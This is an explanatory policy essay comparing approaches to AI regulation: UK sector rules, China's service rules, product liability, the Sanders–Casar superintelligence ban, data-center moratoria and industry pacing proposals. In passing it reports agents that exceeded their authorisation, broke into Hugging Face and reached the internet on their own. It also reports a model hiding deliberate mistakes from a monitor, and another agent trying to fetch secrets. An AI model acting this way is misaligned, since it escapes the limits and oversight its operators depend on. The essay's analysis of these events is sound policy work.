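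In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including in access to models, control of internal use, and the power to stop a release. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. A new regulator, separate from the institute, could then pause high-risk training and block or suspend a product, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

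The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected that course in December. In Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he argues that compulsory testing could cost Britain access to models made in America and China. The government would rather pursue international agreement through its 2027 presidency of the G20. That worry is a reasonable objection to a power that a foreign developer could escape by leaving the British market, but a poor reason to refuse whistleblower protection or incident reporting by companies already in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

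The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may give ministers some of these powers anyway. It covers essential services such as energy, water and health, and the House of Lords added a clause on AI agents. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that if an energy company used a foreign model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, which the government could inspect and penalise. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with one.

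### China's rules for particular services

China regulates by type of service, mostly through one agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China. It introduced rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, for deepfakes and other synthetic media in January 2023, and for generative AI services that August. In 2025 it added labelling rules for AI-made content, and that December it proposed rules for human-like chatbots, which would have to remind users to take a break after two hours.

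A public chatbot that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, specified how companies should test such a chatbot. At least 90% of its answers to 1,000 or more sampled questions had to be acceptable. It had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The last requirement stopped companies from passing with a chatbot that refused almost everything.

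| | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who regulates? | The existing regulator in each field | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration |
| What brings AI under the rules? | Use in a regulated activity | Offering a listed type of service to the public |
| Is there a check before launch? | Only where the field already requires one | Yes, for services that could influence public opinion |
| Do the AI rules cover a developer's internal use? | No specific frontier rules; testing is voluntary | The generative AI measures exempt it |

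China's check comes earlier than any in Britain's general approach, but it mainly concerns what a chatbot says, and part of its purpose is political censorship. A model that can break into a company's network could still pass by refusing to answer forbidden questions. Chinese authorities discussed loss of control and help with weapons in a 2025 safety framework, but it is not binding.

### What approval costs and prevents

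Economists have studied drug approval for half a century, so it offers the best evidence on what burdens review before sale imposes and what harms it prevents. The FDA's most famous success was keeping thalidomide off the American market. The sedative caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but in very few Americans, because the reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it without better safety data.

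Congress responded in 1962 by requiring proof that new drugs work. Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the law passed, and concluded that the law cost patients more than it saved them. The law was probably not the only cause of the decline, because Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, though less steeply than in America.

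A later reform sped up the FDA's reviews. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. Even the lowest estimate of the gain is two and a half times the highest estimate of the loss. Much of the harm from requiring approval, then, came from having too few reviewers, which a government can fix without lowering its standards.

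In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more later safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that the first high-risk medical device of a new type spent 7.2 months longer in review than those that followed. The first generative AI medical devices may face a similar delay.

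Sector rules can be as burdensome as any frontier law. Reason blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry, and uses this to argue against the AI Kill Switch Act. But those approvals come from aviation regulation, which is a sector system. Smith cites GovAI research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier law, so other rules or commercial choices must explain the delays there.

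The drug studies are most useful for judging products such as the stroke software, where reviewers can count the patients harmed and the maker can withdraw the product. They provide little evidence about irreversible disasters, because no drug in the data could have caused one.

### Product liability

Product liability makes a company pay for harm that its defective product has caused. Some opponents of frontier rules prefer it to approval because officials do not have to predict which models are dangerous. Makers of harmless products pay no damages, and the developer, who knows most about the model, has a reason to make it safe.

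David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made this case in September after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace. In a post carried by Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he said that the companies already faced massive liability for a damaging cyberattack, could slow down without permission, and did not need an approval process that "supersedes product liability". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he advised "then don't do it" to a developer that could not control its technology.

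A simple formula shows when liability gives a developer enough reason to be careful. Its expected payment is

p × q × min(L, A)

where p is the probability of the harm, q is the chance that victims can prove their case, L is the loss, and A is the most the developer can pay. Liability works well when victims can nearly always prove their case and the company can afford to compensate them. The payment then equals the expected harm, p × L.

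The second condition fails in a catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most $100 million. A $200 million safeguard that halved the risk would cut the expected harm by $2.5 billion but the developer's expected payment by only $50 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it. If the disaster killed everyone, the developer would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to sue.

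Harms that are hard to trace violate the first condition. A criminal might combine two companies' models, or a rejected job applicant might never learn that software was involved. If victims can prove only one case in ten, the developer pays for a tenth of the harm. Courts could in theory multiply the damages by ten, but only up to what the company can pay.

American law has not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character.AI over the suicide of a teenager who had used its chatbot, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

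European law will become clearer when the EU's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The rules cover software and do not require victims to prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used these rules to recover its losses from the July break-in. Individuals also cannot claim for damage to property used solely for work.

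Supporters of liability reply to the problem of scale that governments could require developers to carry insurance, which would raise A and give insurers a reason to inspect safeguards. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could have become disasters. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify. Weil's proposal is the better answer for risks too large to insure, but it depends on a smaller accident happening first and on courts agreeing about how close it came to disaster.

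Sacks's choice between liability and regulation is a false one, as the AI critic Gary Marcus argues in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). The Great American AI Act draft, for example, would have left state product liability claims intact, according to McGuireWoods. Regulation can also make lawsuits easier, because incident reports and audit records give victims evidence they could not get on their own.

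### Harms that fall between sectors

The July break-in exposes two of the main gaps in sector regulation. Hugging Face hosts AI models, so it has no equivalent of a bank examiner or a medical regulator. The agents were inside a developer's testing system, so there was no finished product to review. Britain's cyber bill would not fully close the first gap because it covers only 12 sectors. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Birt proposed a single cyber regulator with a wider remit, but that the government has so far rejected the idea.

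One reply is to regulate what an AI agent may do, whatever the sector. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, suggests light rules for an assistant that summarises memos and strict ones for an agent that can log in to live systems, run code or spend money. The strict rules would require limited credentials, human approval for important actions, detailed logs and a reliable way to shut the agent down. Such rules could cover internal use and would not require a definition of superintelligence. But the agents in July went beyond what OpenAI had authorised, so the rules would also have to require tests of whether the limits hold.

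A fault in one model can also spread across sectors without any regulator noticing. Suppose ten regulators each receive an average of four unexplained AI incident reports a month, and a faulty update adds two to each regulator's total. Six reports would not alarm any of them, because if reports arrive independently, each regulator would receive six or more by chance in about one month in five. But together they would have 60 reports instead of the usual 40, and a total that high would occur by chance in only about one month in 500.

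Pooling reports would solve much of this problem at little cost, but the regulators would need to know which model was behind each incident and to hear about minor incidents too. Miller writes that under the British bill, companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Miller's company, HelmGuard, found one of its own agents trying to fetch secrets from live systems, but the company's defences stopped the agent, so there was no incident to report.

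Sector regulators may still lack access to the developer. A hospital regulator can question the hospital and the device's maker, but neither may know why the model failed. Legislators can extend a sector regulator's reach to suppliers. Since January 2025, for example, British financial regulators have been able to supervise suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system, which could include an AI developer. They could then demand evidence that the developer's service will not fail in a way that disrupts the banks. But they would lack both the mandate and the expertise to investigate whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen.

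## Bans, moratoria and approval before release

A bank regulator can keep a model out of banks but cannot stop its developer from training it or releasing it to everyone else. Four American proposals would give the government power over training or release, to very different degrees. The mildest would make federal testing compulsory. Anthropic has proposed adding the authority to block a release. Two bills by Senator Bernie Sanders go further. One would halt data center construction, and the other would pause frontier development and ban superintelligence.

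| | S. 2938 | S. 4214 | S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations | A site used for AI "at scale", or a site above 20 megawatts with certain equipment | For the pause, 10^25 operations; for the ban, superintelligence or a "precursor" trait |
| What it forbids | Release by a developer that stays out of federal testing | Building or upgrading AI data centers | Developing or deploying the system |
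| What lifts the restriction | Taking part in the tests | New laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly end the moratorium | For the pause, a working AI department with rules in place; for the ban, only another act of Congress |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | None stated | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
| Introduced | September 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |

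None of the three bills has left committee, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

### Testing, and the power to refuse

S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Developers would have to hand over a model's code, weights and training data on request. Testers would attack the model as a skilled criminal might, estimate how likely it is to deceive people or escape control, and give the developer a report.

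The report has no legal consequence. The bill sets no score that a model must reach, and it does not make the developer wait for the results. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if the testers had found that it helps people make nerve gas. A company could also use an untested model internally, because the bill's definition of "deploy" covers only access outside the developer's custody.

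The bill defines loss of control so broadly that it includes any behaviour contrary to instructions, such as a chatbot writing 300 words when asked for 200. The broad definition does little harm while the tests only collect data, but it would matter a great deal if Congress later made the findings grounds for refusing a release. Congress might do that, because the programme is partly meant to prepare for stricter rules. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing, and the programme would have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, among them nationalisation.

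The minimum fine is $365 million a year. A court could set a higher fine, but a developer with billions in revenue might treat the minimum as a cost of doing business. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, but the duty to take part does not end with it. Read literally, the bill would then forbid any release above the threshold, because no developer could meet that duty.

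Legisletter's *S. 2938* records no floor debate on the bill. The idea may continue in other legislation, since a summary from Sen. Blackburn's office describes a broader bill with an evaluation programme of the same name.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed government testing backed by the authority to block a release, which S. 2938 does not grant. Anthropic would lose more from a block than almost any other company, which makes the proposal more credible, but a demanding test could also keep out smaller rivals.

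If officials do nothing, a new model can go on sale when the government only has the power to block it, but not when the law requires approval. Suppose developers want to release 60 frontier models a year and the testers have time for 20. The other 40 would go on sale untested under a power to block and would wait under an approval requirement. A shortage of testers therefore makes the first system lax and the second slow. Hiring more testers would improve both, and could shorten approval delays, as with drug reviews.

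### The data center moratorium

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, would restrict the buildings that AI runs in. A site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling for its hardware or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of servers. This second test does not depend on what the computers do, so it could cover a supercomputer for weather forecasting.

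From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading such a site. Existing sites could keep running and training very large models. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 20 megawatts supports about 14,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, these chips would perform 10^26 operations in under seven months. The moratorium would therefore slow the growth of computing power without limiting any particular training run. It might also stop companies from replacing old chips with faster ones, depending on how a court read "upgrading".

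To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that together

- require the government to review and approve AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective;
- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the wealth it creates; and
- ensure that new data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and have the consent of the communities they affect.

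One of these laws must also expressly terminate the moratorium. A later Congress can repeal any statute by an ordinary vote, so the conditions do not bind it. In practice, requiring express termination stops a builder from arguing in court that some other AI law has already met the conditions and ended the moratorium by implication. It also means that the moratorium never ends if Congress does nothing.

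The bill would let the Energy Secretary demand documents, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but it contains no fines or prison terms. A separate section would prohibit exports of chips and computers for AI data centers or other large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws on everything from union jobs to local consent, so this would stop nearly all such exports and make it harder for American companies to build the same data centers abroad.

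Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on roughly 45 data center measures in the November midterms and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Voters were worried mainly about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the results are good evidence of support for local control of data centers but weak evidence of support for halting AI research.

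### What the superintelligence ban would forbid

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The pause would begin at once. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

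Companies that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that dissolves the company and permanently ends its business. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

The ban's scope depends on what counts as superintelligence, and the wording changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that match human performance. The sponsors' later release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed it, and Stan describes the bill's text the same way. The table compares these versions with S. 2938 and with an October 2025 public statement calling for a prohibition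 on superintelligence.

| Source | Performance compared with people | Range of tasks | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| S. 2938 | Equal or better | Most domains or tasks | Must also work autonomously for long periods and potentially modify itself to escape control |
| Sanders and Casar, early summary | Equal or better | A broad range | None |
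| Sanders and Casar, bill as introduced | Better | Most domains | None |

Both Sanders and Casar versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, however it compares with people on other tasks.

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceed" would make prosecution harder. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said then that the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have used that remark to argue that Astra matches people across a broad range of tasks. It would be harder to show that Astra exceeds them in most domains, especially as Epoch AI found that neither Astra nor five other models met its standard for an employee.

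The answer still depends on which people the court compares the model with. A frontier model writes better code and answers medical questions better than the average adult, but a leading surgeon or novelist would fare much better against it. The answer also depends on how the court divides skills into domains. A model that beats people at mathematics, programming and translation, but not at management, teaching, negotiation or scientific judgement, exceeds them in three domains out of seven. If the court split programming into web design, databases and security, the same model would exceed them in five out of nine and become illegal. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, so Congress would need to name the comparison group and the tasks.

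### Whether existing models would be caught

A separate part of the bill makes this question less important, because it would probably cover today's frontier models whether or not they are superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes a ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. One is enough. Existing models seem to have several of them already:

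| Reported trait | Evidence from existing models |
|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI |
| Can get around restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity |
| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, as a precaution |
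| Can deceive humans | Astra hid deliberate mistakes from a monitor when researchers told it to |

The first trait matters most because developers are working hard to strengthen it. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier, as Reason points out, and the sponsors say in their press release that today's models can automate research and hack into computers.

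A defence lawyer's one good reply would be that a listed trait must be something that could lead to superintelligence. A court could use that condition to exclude trivial cases, such as a poker program that deceives people whenever it bluffs, but the argument would not work for Astra.

The sponsors may expect companies to remove these abilities instead of deleting the models, since the department's tasks include supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities. But nobody knows how to remove a model's ability to do AI research without also removing its ability to write software. A university that kept a deceptive model to study deception could also break the ban on possession.

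The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. Frontier developers cannot be sure which abilities a training run will produce, but they know that their next model may be better at hacking. Their engineers could therefore risk prison by doing their ordinary work, even if they hoped the model would be harmless. That risk would be a strong deterrent and could stop frontier development even without the pause.

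Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. It might attract some Republicans, but it needs a definition that the longer bill does not provide. CityNews notes that some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that works fully autonomously. The broad definition would cover programmers using one model to write code for the next, as they have for years, while the narrow one would let a company avoid the ban by having a person approve each step.

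### What a pause on fine-tuning would stop

The pause covers the development of systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, so its scope depends on whether "development" includes changes to existing models. Developers regularly fine-tune models to fix errors, to adapt them to a hospital's records, and to make them resist newly discovered tricks for getting instructions on making a weapon. If the pause stopped all fine-tuning, attackers would keep finding new tricks, and developers could no longer train their models to resist them. Filters outside the model would still help, but the model itself would become less secure the longer the pause lasted.

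Leaving fine-tuning out would be worse for the bill's purpose, because it could also exempt reinforcement learning. A pause on only new initial training would have let OpenAI go ahead with the large run it held back in August.

An exemption for safety work would be easy to exploit, because the same method can make a model refuse more requests or attack computers more effectively, and a developer could describe almost any improvement as a safety fix. Congress could instead exempt small changes. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a limit of 1% would allow fine-tuning runs of up to 3.6 × 10^23 operations. That is more than enough for a repair, but far less than a reinforcement learning run that adds 10 or 20% to the total. The limit would have to apply to all changes combined, or a developer could split a large run into many small ones. The department would still need to test the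 result, since even a small run can remove safeguards.

### Who should have to prove what

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published its superintelligence statement in October 2025. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The proposed prohibition has no fixed length, unlike the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter. Sanders quoted the statement in the findings of the data center bill.

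Supporters of a ban want developers to prove that their systems are safe, because developers know the most about those systems and profit from them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, points out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had found their own way onto the internet in July. If the company did not notice sooner, a regulator would have had little chance of proving the danger in advance. Some of the developers' staff agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

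Sanders's office also argues that voluntary promises have failed. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that they would stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and the office says none has taken meaningful steps to do so. This criticism is unfair to OpenAI, which held back some of Astra's training for several weeks, but it is reasonable for Anthropic, which dropped its unconditional promise.

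Moving the burden of proof from the government to the developer can stop more dangerous models, but it can also block more safe ones. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 proposed models are dangerous. If the government must show danger, it might use a test that catches 80% of the dangerous models (40) and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones (95). If the developer must show safety, the test might be strict enough to stop 98% of the dangerous models (49) but also 40% of the safe ones (380).

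| Who must prove the case | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government, by showing danger | 40 | 10 | 95 |
| The developer, by showing safety | 49 | 1 | 380 |

The stricter rule stops nine more dangerous models but also blocks 285 more safe ones, or about 32 for each dangerous model stopped. It is worth having if releasing a dangerous model does more than 32 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That is clearly true of a model that could help start a pandemic, but probably not of software that gives bad tax advice, so a higher burden of proof makes more sense for a few frontier models than for AI in general.

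In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI. Marcus prefers a rule suggested by Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute. Under it, developers could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they can control them. Work on less capable and more specialised tools could continue. Aguirre's rule gives developers a reason to invest in safety, because success would let them proceed. Under a permanent ban, they could not proceed until Congress changed the law, however good their safety research was.

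That is a better rule, although with today's tests, requiring "high assurance" could prevent development for as long as the ban would. The October 2025 statement is less practical than Aguirre's rule because it doesn't specify who decides when scientists have reached a consensus, and a determined minority might prevent a consensus for decades.

### Benefits, enforcement and pauses that do not end

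The bill would delay the benefits of frontier models and give up those of superintelligence altogether. Roll Call reports that Casar is excited about possible "medical breakthroughs" and stresses that the bill would not pause all AI. Specialised programs can do a great deal. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, was trained with less than a thousandth of the compute at which the pause would begin. But general-purpose models also help researchers write code, read papers and plan experiments, and specialised programs could do only part of that work.

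Lower compute thresholds are harder to enforce. The table shows what a developer would need to finish training in 100 days, using the same chips as in the data center example.

| Training compute | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 | About 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^27 | About 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

An inspector could hardly miss a 400-megawatt site, but a 4-megawatt one could fit inside an ordinary data center, and renting its chips would cost about $14 million. Supporters can reply that the companies most likely to build superintelligence are large and well known, that their employees could report violations, and that the threat of prison would make a secret project hard to staff. This argument is convincing for American developers at the frontier. It is weaker for a small group that trains a 10^25-FLOP model in secret, though such a group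 would also be further from superintelligence.

The pause might also last much longer than its supporters expect. The reported condition for ending it, a fully staffed department with clear rules, has no deadline, and a president could manipulate it. One who opposed the new department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it by quickly filling them with people who would write weak rules. President Trump is unlikely to sign the bill in any case. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes his promise to the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", by which he seems to have meant AI in general.

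Earlier pauses on research and technology have lasted from months to decades. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Seven months later, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they replaced the suspension with safety rules. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed in December 2017, once it had a review process. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise, and the ban was still in force when President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. The ban limited speed instead of noise, so a manufacturer could not satisfy it by building a quieter supersonic aircraft.

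The Asilomar suspension ended quickly partly because the biologists could already describe safer experiments, such as using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. AI developers have no equivalent for superintelligence. Supporters of a pause can therefore fairly object to a fixed end date, because a developer could wait for the date without making anything safer. Congress could instead set a deadline for the department to publish its rules and, if the department missed it, require a vote every year to extend the pause. Legislators would then have to decide whether the delay was still worthwhile.

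### What past precaution and past delay have cost

Nuclear power provides some of the best evidence that precaution can kill people. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the shutdowns. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, far more than their highest estimate of the benefits from avoiding accidents and nuclear waste. In the version they published in 2022, they lowered their cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion but reached the same conclusion.

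Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident. Electricity prices rose, and people used less heating. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimate that this led to at least 1,280 additional deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 cities they studied. They estimate that the shutdown caused more deaths than the accident itself.

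Neither study applies directly to AI, because economists know how many people coal smoke kills but nobody can say which deaths a paused model would have prevented. The worst nuclear accident was also far smaller than the catastrophes that supporters of the superintelligence ban fear. But both governments looked mainly at the danger they were removing and too little at what people would do instead. Legislators who pause AI should consider the older, less secure models that people would keep using.

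Acting too late has also done great harm. The European Environment Agency collected 14 case studies in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), on subjects such as asbestos, overfishing and industrial chemicals. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about the effects of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. The agency cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link to a rare cancer was already plausible, rather than in 1993, would have prevented about 34,000 deaths in the Netherlands and saved 41 billion guilders (roughly €19 billion).

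The agency chose these cases because governments had acted late, so they cannot show how often early warnings are right. In its second volume, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms and concluded that only four clearly were. The four were a feared swine flu epidemic in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a disease of maize. In most of the others, the danger was real or scientists were still unsure. This suggests that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms, but it does not mean that 84 of every 88 warnings are correct, because nobody has counted the warnings that people forgot.

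Precautions taken against false alarms also differ in how easily a government can reverse them. American regulators proposed banning saccharin in 1977 after it caused cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead, then dropped the label in 2000 when the evidence showed little danger to people. Germany cannot reverse its nuclear phase-out as easily, because plant operators have begun dismantling the reactors. A pause on training would be relatively easy to reverse, since developers would still have their models, chips and most of their staff when it ended. Dissolving a company would be harder to reverse, as with dismantling a reactor, so Congress should demand much stronger evidence before allowing it.

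## Slowing development without stopping it

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Developers keep training models, but more slowly, or only as fast as their safeguards improve. During a pause, they stop training models above some threshold until somebody lifts the restriction. But the two can overlap. For example, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed, and lists a short pause as the first of its four options.

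### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The statement had 1,224 signatures a day later (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement.

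Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, found the wording much too soft. He argued that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was 2–20% or 90%. Mowshowitz defended the narrow request because people could support it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether it was time to slow down.

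On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for progress to slow immediately. Amodei argued that this was necessary because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable group of agents that misbehaved as OpenAI's had in July might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The plan has three steps.

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its training methods and safety promises as well as its finished models.
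2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this does not endorse any policy. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

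President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had told developers they could slow down without permission, argued that if Amodei truly believed frontier AI could end humanity, he had no business running Anthropic (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). That is a fair challenge to Amodei's consistency, but it does not answer the argument for coordination, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to rivals without slowing the industry.

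In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects from the opposite side, arguing that the industry should not police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company winning the race. Amodei has since conceded that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly. The question was about rules that might slow AI as a side effect, so the result probably overstates support for slowing AI on purpose.

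### How much time a limit buys

Researchers often measure progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips do the work of twice as many. When effective compute normally grows by a factor G each year, cutting it once by a factor k costs

t = log k / log G

years. If G is 10, halving effective compute costs log 2 / log 10, or 0.3 years, which is about 3.6 months. Growth then resumes at the old rate and the developer stays 3.6 months behind its old schedule.

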